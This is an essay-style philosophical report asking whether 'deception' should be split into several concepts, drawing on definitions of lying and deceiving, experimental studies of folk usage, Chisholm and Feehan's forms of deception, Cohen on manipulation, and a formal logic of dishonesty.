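# Is Deception One Concept or Several?

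## The standard definition of deception and what splitting it would mean

To deceive is to cause false beliefs in others, and most philosophical accounts add that this must be deliberate. Philosophers study deception alongside lying and trust, lawyers meet it in fraud cases, economists in biased reporting, and biologists in animal signals. Researchers on artificial intelligence have begun to apply the word to language models. The word is applied to quite different cases. A swindler tells a deliberate lie, a friend passes on a rumour in good faith, a seller keeps quiet about a leaking roof, and a predatory firefly copies the mating flashes of the species it eats. These cases may not share one property that a single yes-or-no definition could pick out, so careful work may need several concepts.

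The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false". The main problem with this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that it is too broad. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives, and so does a speaker whose hearer misunderstands a true remark. Many philosophers therefore add two conditions, which gives what is known in the literature as the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Those who accept it usually use "mislead" for the wider class of cases. This report uses "misleading" to mean causing false or less accurate beliefs, whatever the intention.

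The intention condition has wide support. Mahon, in *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007), rejected six earlier definitions and settled on a modified version of one of them, under which deceiving is necessarily intentional. The glossary page *Deception* on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI, also includes the word "intentionally". But some philosophers think deceiving can be unintentional, and some writers would leave minds out of the definition altogether. Zack Davis, in *Algorithms of Deception*, suggests that deception is communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions less accurate than those the same listener, reasoning the same way, would have made from honest reports.

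### Deceiving and lying

"Deceive" is what Gilbert Ryle called an achievement or success verb, which names a result rather than an effort. A doctor can treat a patient without curing him, and a person can likewise try to deceive someone without succeeding. On the traditional definition, deception occurs only if someone ends up with a false belief.

A person can lie without being believed, just as a doctor can treat a patient without curing them. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. The most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. None of these requires the lie to succeed.

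The first of those conditions accounts for much of the difference between lying and deceiving. A statement needs conventional signs with a standard meaning, so one can lie in Morse code or by nodding in answer to a question. Wearing a wig or faking a limp can deceive people, but it isn't lying. Kant's example of deceiving without lying was a man who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief.

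People can deceive without lying, and they can also lie without deceiving, sometimes because what they say turns out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins and tells the guards that he is in the cemetery. But Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the accepted definition, Ibbieta lied, since he said what he believed to be false and wanted the guards to believe it, but he did not deceive them about where Gris was.

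Fallis (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, notes that several philosophers have recently denied that every liar even tries to deceive. In one of their examples, due to Thomas Carson, a student tells the dean he did not cheat. He knows the dean punishes only those who confess, and he has no wish for the dean to believe him. If he is lying, then lying is not a species of deception, and findings about one cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

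### Four cases

Four short stories from the encyclopedia's entry on lying show where the definitions differ. In each, the hearer ends up with a false belief.

Steffi correctly believes that there is a talk on Friday about David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", and Paul takes her to mean C. S. Lewis. This is inadvertent misleading, because Steffi causes Paul to form a false belief without intending to.

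On another occasion, Steffi mistakenly believes there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul there is no talk, and he believes her. This is mistaken misleading, in which the speaker passes on a falsehood she believes.

Michael has no belief at all about the condition of a certain bridge. He convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it is in fact dangerous. (The case goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.)

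Pavel, on a train, truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. He knows that Trofim distrusts him and says this so that Trofim will infer he is going to Minsk, which Trofim does. The story comes from a joke, reputedly Freud's favourite, in which Trofim sees through the trick and calls Pavel a liar for telling him the truth. Philosophers need the version in which the trick works, since otherwise Trofim is not deceived. Pavel's remark is a palter, a true statement made in order to create a false belief. It is unusual because it relies on the hearer's distrust, while most palters rely on trust. For example, when John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she replies, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, though she had a date with him the night before.

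| Case | Did the speaker intend the belief the hearer formed? | The speaker's own view of that belief | Dictionary definition | Traditional definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steffi and the two Lewises | No | Would reject it, but does not foresee it | Deceives | Does not deceive |
| Steffi mistaken about Friday | Yes | Thinks it true | Deceives | Does not deceive |
| Michael and the bridge | Yes | Has no view | Deceives | Does not deceive |
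| Pavel and Trofim | Yes | Knows it is false | Deceives | Deceives |

People often describe the traditional definition as the dictionary's plus intention, but the table suggests that this description is incomplete. The intention condition excludes only the Lewis case. Mistaken Steffi *did* intend Paul to believe that there was no talk on Friday, and that belief was false. She doesn't count as a deceiver because the traditional definition also requires that the deceiver know or believe the thing to be false, and this condition excludes Michael too. (One could read "intentionally" more strictly, as intending that the belief be false, and then mistaken Steffi fails both conditions.) The traditional definition therefore adds two conditions to the dictionary's, and it is possible to accept one and alter the other. Carson does this in a definition that covers Michael, which requires that the deceiver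 intentionally cause a belief that is false and that he does not himself believe to be true.

### The components

Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, list the issues that a definition of deceiving has to settle, including what the deceiver and the deceived each know or believe, the means, whether omissions count, what exactly the deceiver intends, whether the act has to be aimed at the person it deceives, and how to identify the effect on that person's beliefs. They add that an adequate account, "should there ever be one", is bound to be complicated. Five components cover most of these issues for the purpose of comparing definitions from several fields.

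The first is the act, which may be a true or false statement, a gesture, a uniform or a silence.

Cases also differ in their effect on belief. Someone may gain a false belief, keep one they would otherwise have dropped, lose a true belief, or never acquire it. Removing or preventing a true belief without creating a false one is called negative deception, and whether it is deception at all is contested. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished causing each of the four effects from allowing it, which gave them eight forms of deception.

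The speaker may also believe the thing is false, believe it is true, or, like Michael, have no particular belief about it. Intention is separate from belief, since Michael and mistaken Steffi both intend their hearers to believe something that neither speaker thinks is false.

The last component is what sustains the behaviour. Someone or something may keep misleading others because it brings some benefit, because natural selection favours it, or because a training process rewards it. The traditional definition does not include this component, and the four cases cannot illustrate it because each is a single episode. It matters a great deal for the firefly, which misleads male after male and presumably intends nothing about their beliefs. The word "systematically" adds this component to Davis's proposal.

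One can describe cases component by component without deciding which of them are deception. Mechner (2010), in *Anatomy of Deception*, works roughly in this way. He sorts forms of deception by whether the effect on the deceived is direct or indirect, whether it rests on misperception, non-perception or misprediction, whether it is intentional, and whether it is gradual or sudden. A definition does something further. It selects some components and declares them jointly necessary and sufficient, which turns the description into a predicate, a term that each case either satisfies or does not. Write C for "the speaker causes the hearer to believe something false", I for "the speaker intends the hearer to have that belief", N for "the speaker does not believe it to be true", and B for "the speaker knows or believes it to be false". Then:

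- the dictionary definition is C;
- Carson's definition is C and I and N;
- the traditional definition is C and I and B.

Anyone with consistent beliefs who satisfies B also satisfies N, so these predicates are nested. Pavel satisfies the narrowest, Michael satisfies Carson's but not the traditional one, and both versions of Steffi satisfy only the dictionary's. This nesting is a problem for some of the evidence below.

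### Three claims about "deception"

Someone who says that "deception" is several things could be making any of at least three claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The ambiguity claim is that the English word "deceive" has more than one meaning. As Liu (2025) explains in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, linguists call a word polysemous when it has more than one sense. The senses are usually related. Alfred Mele seems to mean something like this in *Self-deception* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His example is a father who misreads an encyclopedia article and passes the error on to his child. Mele writes that the father has deceived the child "in one legitimate sense of the word", though not intentionally.

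The looseness claim is also about English, but under it "deception" has a single meaning, with no sharp boundary and with some examples better than others. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on human performance by a panel of the US National Academies, takes a view of this sort when it describes the types of deception as bearing at best a family resemblance to one another. The phrase "family resemblance" is Wittgenstein's, and it means that members of a class may overlap in various features without any one feature being common to all.

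The splitting claim is that theorists should, in careful work, replace the word "deception" with several terms, each with its own conditions. This recommendation doesn't depend on what the word means in English, and theorists could follow it with or without keeping a general term that covers the new ones.

The evidence for ambiguity is linguistic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) sets out the standard tests. One is to look for a sentence that seems to contradict itself but can be true, such as "That bank isn't a bank." "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" fails this test because "aunt" has a single, general meaning that covers both maternal and paternal aunts. For deception, the test is whether "Steffi deceived Paul, but she didn't deceive him" has a sensible reading. A second test applies one occurrence of the word to two uses. "The colours and the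 feathers are light" sounds like a pun, and if "the mirror and the swindler both deceived him" does too, that is some evidence that "deceived" has two senses. A third test, from Aristotle, is to try to find one definition that covers all the uses and to suspect ambiguity only if the attempt fails.

These tests work well for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", but badly when one alleged sense is a special case of another, as with "dog", which can mean any member of the species or only the male. The alleged senses of "deceive" are related in this second way, since everyone who deceives in the traditional sense also deceives in the dictionary sense. In such cases, a sentence may sound contradictory only because one sense entails the other, and it takes training to tell. Aristotle's test has the same weakness. The dictionary definition covers all uses of "deceive", but that doesn't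 rule out a second, narrower sense, since the wide meaning of "dog" also covers the males. Evidence from other languages is of limited help too. Croatian has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, but that doesn't make "uncle" ambiguous in English.

If the tests find no ambiguity, "deceive" is not necessarily loose, because it could be a general term with sharp boundaries, like "aunt". Support for looseness would have to come from people's judgements about many cases, especially cases where competent speakers hesitate or disagree even when they know all the facts. I think ratings of how *good* an example is are not enough in any such study, since a penguin is a poor example of a bird but still fully a bird. The family resemblance thesis is stronger and needs more support, since it fails if someone can name a property that all the accepted cases share and the rejected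 ones lack.

Neither kind of evidence settles whether to split. An anthropologist who studies inheritance through the male line may well want the two Croatian words even though "uncle" is unambiguous, and an economist doesn't need two technical terms for "bank" even though the word is ambiguous, because economics doesn't deal with riverbanks. The case for splitting depends on whether cases that differ in one component also differ in their causes, in what stops them, or in who is to blame. For example, telling Steffi the facts will stop her misleading Paul about Friday, because she is mistaken, but it won't stop Pavel, who already knows them. One reason not to split is that some claims hold of all four cases, and a theorist might not want to state each claim four times. Every hearer is worse informed about the matter than they suppose and would have gained from checking with a reliable second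 source.

Some of the dispute may also be verbal. Chalmers explains in *Verbal Disputes* that a dispute is verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only about the language for describing them. Two people might agree on everything Michael said, believed and intended, and on what happened to Gertrude's beliefs, and still argue over whether he "deceived" her. Their argument is verbal if they have nothing left to argue about once they stop using the word. But if they find that one of them blames Michael as much as they would blame a liar and the other does not, they have a real disagreement about blame.

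Splitting also comes in degrees. Philosophers who hold the traditional definition and use "mislead" for the wider class already have two terms, with deception as one kind of misleading. A theorist could go further and divide misleading into lies, palters, inadvertent misleading and mistaken misleading, each with its own conditions. This would keep a yes-or-no answer to "was Paul misled?" and add a second question about how. A theorist could also drop the general category and report only the components. That gives up the single answer, so defenders of this option would have to show that nobody needs it.

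## How people use the word deceive

Steffi was wrong about Friday's talk, and Paul believed what she told him. Someone might say "She deceived him, but she didn't mean to," or "She didn't deceive him, she was wrong herself." Both remarks sound like ordinary English, yet they seem to conflict over what "deceive" means. The word may be ambiguous or loosely used, or it may have one general sense that people often take to suggest more than it means. The linguists' tests bear on this, and so do some experiments, though most of the experiments concern lying.

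### Tests for ambiguity

Many tests for ambiguity fail when one alleged sense of a word is a special case of the other. Zwicky and Sadock describe a test for this situation in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975). If a word has both a general sense and a specific one, a speaker should be able to assert the general sense and deny the specific one without contradiction. "That isn't a dog; it's a bitch" is fine because "dog" can mean a male dog, but "That isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction because "lion" has no separate sense for males.

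"She didn't deceive him, she was wrong herself" sounds like the sentence about the dog, which suggests that "deceive" has a narrow sense. "She deceived him, but she didn't mean to" suggests that it also has a wide sense, because the sentence wouldn't work if "deceive" always implied intention. "Swindle" does imply intention, so "She swindled him, but she didn't mean to" is hard to make sense of. If the same speaker accepts both sentences about Steffi that use "deceive", that is some evidence that the word is ambiguous.

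People may say "she didn't deceive him" of someone who misled him unintentionally, but this isn't strong evidence that "deceive" has a separate sense that requires intention. People sometimes use "not" to reject what a word suggests even when the word applies. Someone who says "It isn't warm out, it's boiling" doesn't mean that the day is cool. "Deceive" suggests intention, partly because a speaker who wanted to leave intention open could have said "mislead". So "she didn't deceive him" may reject only the suggestion of intention, in which case one general sense of "deceive" is enough to cover both intentional and unintentional cases.

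Other verbs, such as "wake", "frighten" and "offend", also apply whether or not anyone intends the effect, and nobody concludes that each of them has two meanings. The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed testing an alleged ambiguity by asking whether it would surprise us to find a language with separate words for the two senses. If it would, that counts against the ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity, it might well surprise us to find a language with two versions of every action verb, one for intentional and one for unintentional action. Kripke also thought that philosophers posit ambiguities too easily when they meet a counterexample, and called this "the lazy man's approach". On his advice, one general sense is the better guess unless we are forced to posit a second.

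"Appearances deceive" raises a different problem, because an appearance has no intentions. "Appearances deceive, and so do swindlers" sounds slightly comic, like "The colours are light, and so are the feathers". This might mean that "deceive" has a separate sense when applied to appearances, but this kind of oddness depends heavily on wording. The encyclopedia's example, "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age", sounds odd, but "still thought provoking although yellowed with age" does not. Similarly, "The light deceived her at first, and then the guide did" sounds almost normal.

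Using a word both literally and metaphorically in one sentence also produces this oddness. "Life and the 401 are highways" sounds odd because only the 401 is a road, but that doesn't show that "highway" has two literal senses. "Appearances deceive" could be a metaphor of this kind, or a dead metaphor that has become an ordinary sense of the word, like "deadline", which once meant a line that people were killed for crossing. Alfred Mele's example "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car" is less like a metaphor, since "deceived" there just means "mistaken". Still, that use doesn't make everything that causes a mistake a deceiver.

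Sentences that apply one verb to two cases can't show whether "deceive" has a separate sense that requires intention. "I saw his duck and swallow under the table and I saw hers too" can't mean that he had birds and she made movements, because both halves must use the same sense. But if "deceive" has a wide sense that covers both intentional and unintentional cases, "Pavel deceived a friend, and so did Steffi" can be true of both people in that sense. The sentence will then sound fine whether or not "deceive" also has a narrow sense that requires intention. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* similarly suggests that tests of this design may be much harder to carry out than linguists had thought.

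### Coleman and Kay's study of "lie"

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tried a different approach, in *Prototype Semantics*. They proposed that "lie" has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. It has a prototype, a clearest kind of case, which combines three elements:

- the statement is false;
- the speaker believes it to be false;
- the speaker intends to deceive the hearer.

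A statement with only one or two of the elements could still be a lie, though a less clear one. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of elements present and absent, and asked people whether the speaker in each had lied. Mary's reply about Valentino's mononucleosis, from one of these stories, has the intention to deceive but neither of the other two elements.

To find out which elements mattered most, Coleman and Kay compared stories that differed in exactly two of them. For example, one story might have a false statement that the speaker believed, and another a true statement that the speaker disbelieved, with the same intention in both. The element present in the higher-scoring story mattered more. The design allows six such comparisons, because there are three pairs of elements and the third element can be present or absent for each pair. In the passage that the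 language blog hellog (2016) quotes, they report a consistent order, in which believing the statement false mattered most, the intention to deceive came second, and actual falsity mattered least.

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, notes that 70% of Coleman and Kay's participants called it a lie when a speaker, intending to deceive, said something she believed was false but that turned out to be true. The remaining 30% knew all the facts, so their disagreement is equally consistent with one vague concept and with two precise ones. The Oxford English Dictionary defines lying as making "a false statement with the intention to deceive", and anyone who follows that definition strictly will say that this speaker didn't lie.

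*The definition of lie* (Sweetser, 2012) traces the prototype of a lie to people's everyday models of how they exchange information. This suggests why cases with only some of the elements of a lie are hard to judge. If speakers normally know what they are talking about, a person who says something false usually knows it is false and usually wants the hearer to believe it. Because these three elements mostly occur together, people get little practice in deciding which of them the word "lie" requires. The same is true of "deceive", since most people who cause a false belief on purpose also know that it is false.

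### From lying to deceiving

Coleman and Kay's ranking of the elements of lying does not apply to deception. One of those elements is the intention *to deceive*, so their analysis uses the word "deceive" without explaining it. Falsity also applies to the statement in a lie but to the hearer's belief in a deception.

In his own experiment, Kneer asked about lying and deceiving separately. In the story, a hotel receptionist named Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but he tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. In some versions she is in her office, and in others she has gone out without Ken's knowledge. Ken is human in half of the versions and a robot in the rest. Each participant read one version, and after exclusions Kneer had answers from 333 native English speakers in the United States.

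When the manager was in, making Ken's statement false, 92% said that he had lied. When she was out, making it true, 75% still said so if Ken was a human and 64% if he was a robot, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly everyone said that Ken had actually deceived the guest when the manager was in, but fewer than 20% said so when she was out (Kneer's regression coefficients imply about 97% and 17%). Falsity is therefore close to a requirement for deceiving, though it is the weakest element for lying. The few who said that Ken had deceived the guest even when the manager was out may have been thinking of another belief, since the guest was still wrong about what Ken thought.

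The wording may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants first answered "Did Ken intend to deceive the hotel guest?" and then "Did Ken actually deceive the hotel guest?", and the word "actually" could lead them to treat deceiving as a matter of success. The robot versions also don't show that people will call something a deceiver when it has no intentions, because in every version at least about three in four participants said that Ken intended to deceive.

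Participants may also mean less by "intended to deceive" than philosophers do. Kneer gives the example of Sally, who is married and having an affair with Sue. Everyone at the office knows, and Sally knows they know. As she leaves the Christmas party with Sue, she announces that she will drop Sue off on the way home. This can't fool anyone, but in the studies Kneer cites, most people call such remarks lies and also say the speaker intends to deceive.

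### Varying the intention

Ken always intends to deceive, so his case can't show whether people would call Steffi a deceiver. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep Paul's false belief the same and change only what Steffi intended or believed. There is little direct evidence of this kind about deceiving other people, and the closest experiments are about self-deception.

Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure*, used stories such as that of Beth, whose late father preferred her brothers' company. Beth concentrates on photographs and memories that show his affection for her and comes to believe that she was his favourite. In the first experiment, 160 people rated, from 0 to 100, whether cases like this were self-deception. The researchers varied whether Beth wanted to make herself believe she was the favourite, whether she had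 known the truth "deep down", and whether she ended up believing the falsehood.

Intention made little difference to the ratings. When Beth had known the truth and formed the false belief, the average rating was 86.7 with the intention and 82.6 without it. When she had not known the truth, the ratings were 75.7 with it and 76.8 without it. However, participants didn't fully accept what they had read: when the story said that Beth did not want to make herself believe it, their rating of whether she wanted to was still 68 out of 100. The ratings were also high in every version. Even a version with no intention, no earlier knowledge and no false belief averaged 57.9, which fits none of the main theories of self-deception. The authors suspected that some participants were expressing disapproval of Beth's reasoning.

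A later experiment used yes-or-no questions instead of a sliding scale. Each of 110 people judged 48 cases, which involved four different causes: an intention to deceive oneself, a motive without that intention, a bias unrelated to any wish, and an outside error, such as missing photographs. The percentages are the shares of "yes" answers.

| Cause | False belief, truth known before | False belief, truth not known before | No false belief |
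|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 93% | 84% | 24–25% |
| Motive | 90% | 63% | 10–12% |
| Bias | 80% | 50% | 11–15% |
| Outside error | 64% | 32% | 8–11% |

Here the false belief looks close to a requirement, as it did for Ken's guest. Intention raises the share of "yes" answers over a mere motive by 3 percentage points in one column and 21 in the next, but most people don't require it.

Isern-Mas and Hannikainen then asked whether each participant was applying a definition. They fitted two kinds of model to each person's answers. In a classical model, the chance of a "yes" jumps when a case meets one criterion, which may combine several conditions. In a prototype model, each feature adds its own weight. One prototype model, which fitted ten people, was:

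x = 1.47 × (truth known before) + 2.13 × (bias) + 2.33 × (intention) + 3.58 × (false belief) − 5.70

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the chance of a "yes" is eˣ / (1 + eˣ). That chance is 98% with all four features. With only the bias and the false belief, x is 0.01 and the chance is just over 50%.

The prototype model fitted better for 49 of the 110 people and the classical model for 13. For the other 48, the difference was too small to favour either model. The paper says that most participants used a prototype, but 49 is a majority only of the 62 people this comparison could classify. A second statistical test supports the claim better, because the prototype model improved on the classical one for 64 people and the classical model improved on the prototype for 35.

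It is uncertain how much of this applies to Steffi. People may be more willing to count Beth's case as deception without intention, because she is both deceiver and deceived, and it is hard to see how anyone could deliberately deceive herself. The participants also judged the noun phrase "a case of self-deception", and the authors accept that this wording may have influenced the answers. People may be stricter about "Steffi deceived Paul" because it is an accusation.

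### Other words and other languages

English speakers seem to notice whether a deception is planned, even if the word "deceive" doesn't specify this. Hopper and colleagues collected judgements of how similar 46 deception-related terms are to one another. Premeditation was one aspect underlying the judgements, along with evaluation and detectability, and the terms fell into six families: fictions, playings, lies, crimes, masks and "unlies". These families group different words, though, so they don't show that any single word has six senses.

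Findings about "lie" also vary by language. Adha, in a dissertation at the University of Szeged, tested Coleman and Kay's elements on four groups. Hungarians and Russians gave most weight to whether the speaker believed the statement was false. Indonesians and Chinese gave most weight to whether it *was* false and disregarded the speaker's belief. Peeters (2018), in *(White) lies and (pieux) mensonges*, denies that lying is a universal category and points out that Bislama, a Melanesian creole based on English, has no strict equivalent of the verb "lie". These results concern lying rather than verbs for deceiving, but given such differences, it would be rash to assume that English speakers' use of "deceive" shows how people everywhere divide up the cases.

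### What graded answers can settle

Suppose an experimenter tells people about Steffi and Paul, and half say that she deceived him. Half may be using the dictionary definition and the other half the traditional one. Or each person may have a single loose concept and consider the case borderline. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen's method can distinguish these possibilities because it uses many answers from each person.

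Their method also does not rule out that one person has two sharp senses of the word and switches between them. If she uses the dictionary sense and the traditional sense half the time each, she will always say that Pavel deceived Trofim, about half the time say that Steffi deceived Paul, and never say that someone whose beliefs are all true was deceived. Her answers will look graded even though both senses are sharp.

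An experimenter could try to tell whether a person has two sharp senses of "deceive" or one loose concept by changing the setting. In a story about a fraud trial, a person with two senses should settle on the narrow one and consistently say that Steffi did not deceive Paul, while a person with one loose concept should still hesitate in some cases. The test would be imperfect, because the setting might also change how much weight a person with one loose concept gives to intention. Without such evidence, hesitation about Steffi doesn't favor either explanation.

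## What the deceiver does and what the hearer ends up believing

Most people in Kneer's experiment, and in the later ones on self-deception, did not call something deception unless someone ended up with a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan took a broader view in 1977, arguing that one person can deceive another by removing a true belief or preventing one from forming, and can do so by doing nothing.

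### Eight forms of deception

Chisholm and Feehan distinguished eight forms of deception, in which the deceiver either causes or allows one of the four effects on belief. They called causing the effect deception by commission and allowing it deception by omission. Most of the examples in this table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception.

| Effect on the hearer | By commission | By omission |
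|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Pavel tells Trofim he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim infers Minsk | An employee knows the chief executive was forced out, and lets a colleague read that he resigned for health reasons |
| Keeps a false belief | Parents leave a present signed "Santa Claus" for a child who has begun to doubt | Parents do not correct the child's belief in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Someone distracts a forgetful man so that a memory is gone for good | Someone sees the distraction coming and does not stop it |
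| Never gains a true belief | Someone hides the part of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Someone who knows about the earthquake says nothing |

The first two rows are positive deception, and the last two are negative deception. The second row is fairly uncontroversial, and both Carson and Mahon allow for it. Chisholm and Feehan require that the hearer would have given up the belief without the deceiver's act. By this test, if the child was never going to stop believing in Santa Claus, her parents' signed present did not cause her to keep the belief. The encyclopedia also gives a looser test, which requires only that the act made her less likely to give up the belief.

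Deception by omission is hard to limit. Chisholm and Feehan did not require intention, and almost everyone fails to correct almost everyone else about something. A woman who has read about the earthquake sits silently next to a stranger on a bus, and he remains unaware of it. If "allow" only means "fail to prevent", she deceives him. If deception requires intention, she doesn't, unless she is keeping quiet so that he won't find out. Anyone who accepts deception by omission therefore has a stronger reason to require intention than someone who thinks only acts can deceive.

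The main objection to the last two rows is that the acts in them cause ignorance rather than error. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from someone who wrongly thinks it is Riga. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company called Lacuna erases its clients' memories of past relationships. On this argument, Lacuna makes its clients ignorant but doesn't deceive them. But the clients asked for the procedure, which weakens the example, because their consent may be why "deceive" sounds wrong. Chisholm and Feehan themselves admitted that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

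Other writers side with Chisholm and Feehan. In *Facial deception in humans and ecas* (ECAs are animated characters that hold conversations), Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud call an act or omission deceptive if it is meant to give others a false belief *or* to stop them from believing a truth. Sakama, in *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, calls both "dishonesty" but treats them as separate kinds. One leads another agent to deduce wrong conclusions, and the other stops an agent from finding the correct explanation of what it sees.

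The distinction between positive and negative deception is awkward in practice, as when a seller keeps quiet about a leaking roof. If the buyer assumes the roof is sound, the silence lets a false belief continue, which is positive deception. If the buyer never thinks about the roof, it is negative deception. The seller does the same thing in both cases, probably without knowing which kind of buyer he has, and either buyer ends up with a leaking roof. Being ignorant rather than mistaken helps a buyer before the sale only if he realises he is ignorant, because then he can ask. A buyer who is sure the roof is sound has no reason to ask, and one who never thinks about it doesn't ask either. Negative deception often prevents people from realising that they are ignorant, so it can leave them as unprotected as a false belief would.

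### How the belief has to come about

Suppose Andrew operates on Ben's brain, or drugs him, to make him believe that there are vampires in England, and Ben wakes up believing it. Andrew has intentionally caused a belief he knows to be false, so he satisfies the traditional definition, yet it sounds wrong to say that he deceived Ben. Several philosophers conclude that the deceiver has to work through evidence. On Mahon's definition, as the encyclopedia gives it, the deceiver must bring about evidence, and the other person must form or keep the false belief on the basis of that evidence. Kant's packed bag meets this condition because it is evidence of a journey.

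The philosopher Gary Fuller made a finer distinction. In his view, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book about English vampires and gets Ben to read it, but not if somebody else wrote the book. The verdict on somebody else's book is harder to accept than the one on Andrew's own, which seems right. A salesman who hands a customer another firm's glowing review, knowing that it is nonsense, seems to deceive the customer just as much as if he had written it. A defender of the requirement could reply that the salesman does bring about evidence, since handing over the review suggests that he trusts it. But by that reasoning, Andrew also deceives Ben when he gets him to read somebody else's book.

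Under Mahon's wording, the requirement also leaves only the first two cells in the commission column of Chisholm and Feehan's table as clear cases of deception. Distracting a forgetful man gives him no evidence of anything, and hiding a newspaper takes evidence away. Someone who does nothing brings nothing about, unless the silence is itself a signal. A philosopher who wants to exclude brain surgery but keep negative deception would need a different condition, perhaps that the deceiver must add to the other person's evidence or take some away.

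Stage magic depends on making the audience miss something true and then conclude something false. While they watch the magician's right hand, for example, her left hides the coin. In *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari (2024) criticize formal work for studying misleading talk and neglecting cases like this one. Their logic covers both verbal misdirection, which acts on beliefs, and visual misdirection, which acts on what people observe.

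### Convincing and manipulating

Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, thinks the brain-surgery cases are only the crudest examples of a larger class. He holds that convincing someone of a falsehood is deception, but manipulating someone into a false belief need not be. He gives two examples in which the victim fully exercises their judgement.

In one example, a drug company knows that people associate blue with tranquillity, so it makes its tranquillisers blue. The public comes to believe, falsely, that they are more potent than a rival's orange pills, which contain the same drug. In another, a homeowner has read that certain smells help to sell houses, so she makes hers smell of fresh pine. Buyers then value the house above its market price. Neither seller hides a defect or gives a wrong answer, and although a pill has to be some colour, no colour is truthful or untruthful.

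On Cohen's account, a deceiver gives the victim false information but leaves their judgement working normally, whereas a manipulator makes the judgement itself work badly, for example by drawing attention away from some considerations. Cohen also argues that the seller, unlike the man in Kant's example, conveys no proposition. People standardly take packing a suitcase to mean that the packer is leaving, so Kant's trick conveys something false even though nobody speaks. Blue has no comparable meaning, and nobody could translate it as "our pills are stronger than theirs". Cohen therefore restricts deception to cases in which someone communicates a falsehood that directly causes the false belief.

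For this purpose he counts what a remark conventionally implies, so Mary's true reply about Valentino communicates the falsehood that she hasn't seen him. Pavel's case is harder, because the implied message has to be the one that competent hearers would standardly form in the context, and they would conclude that Pavel is going to Pinsk, which is true. Trofim concludes that Pavel is going to Minsk because he distrusts him. On a strict reading, then, Pavel manipulates Trofim without deceiving him, even though his is the only one of the four original cases that meets the traditional definition. One could reply that between two men who distrust each other this much, the standard reading of "Pinsk" *is* Minsk, but it is unclear how far one can stretch "standard" before it means only "whatever the hearer will in fact conclude".

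Cohen grants that it wouldn't be illogical to call every intentional creation of false beliefs deceptive. He refuses to do so because it would clash with ordinary usage and because deception is normally morally worse than manipulation. He also argues that if the blue pill and the pine scent were deceptions, they couldn't be legitimate ways to sell things. This last argument is weak, because a society can tolerate some deception in selling. The distinction between bad data and bad processing is more useful, because the remedies differ. A buyer who has been lied to about the roof needs a surveyor's report. A buyer influenced by the pine scent already has all the facts about the house, but a warning about the effect of smells or a second visit on a different day might help.

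### Writing the cases in logic

Logicians have tried to state such conditions precisely enough to prove things from them. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use three operators. With a for the speaker, b for the hearer and p for any sentence, they are:

- B(a, p): a believes p;
- I(a, p): a intends p;
- C(a, b, p): a communicates p to b, in words or by other means.

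(These letters are separate from the C, I, N and B used earlier for parts of definitions.) The operators can be nested, so I(a, B(b, p)) means that a intends b to believe p. The axioms guarantee that nobody believes or intends a contradiction and that people are aware of their own beliefs and intentions. They also imply that everyone believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge this as a basic difficulty with logics of this type but don't try to solve it.

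They begin with honesty. A speaker communicates p sincerely if C(a, b, p) and B(a, p), and the communication is intentional if I(a, B(b, p)) holds as well. A lie keeps the communication and the intention and replaces the speaker's belief in p with a belief that p is false. Besides lies, they treat bullshit, withholding information and half-truths. The same operators can express the cases met so far:

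| Case | Formula |
|---|---|
| A lie | C(a, b, p) and B(a, not p) and I(a, B(b, p)) |
| Michael's bluff about the bridge | C(a, b, p) and not B(a, p) and not B(a, not p) and I(a, B(b, p)) |
| Steffi's mistake about Friday | C(a, b, p) and B(a, p) and I(a, B(b, p)) |
| Pavel's remark about Pinsk | C(a, b, p) and B(a, p) and I(a, B(b, not p)) |
| The seller's silence, where p is "the roof leaks" | not C(a, b, p) and B(a, p) and I(a, not B(b, p)) |

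The definition of a bluff needs both of its "not B" conditions. With only "not B(a, p)", every lie would also be a bluff, because anyone who believes that p is false doesn't believe that p is true.

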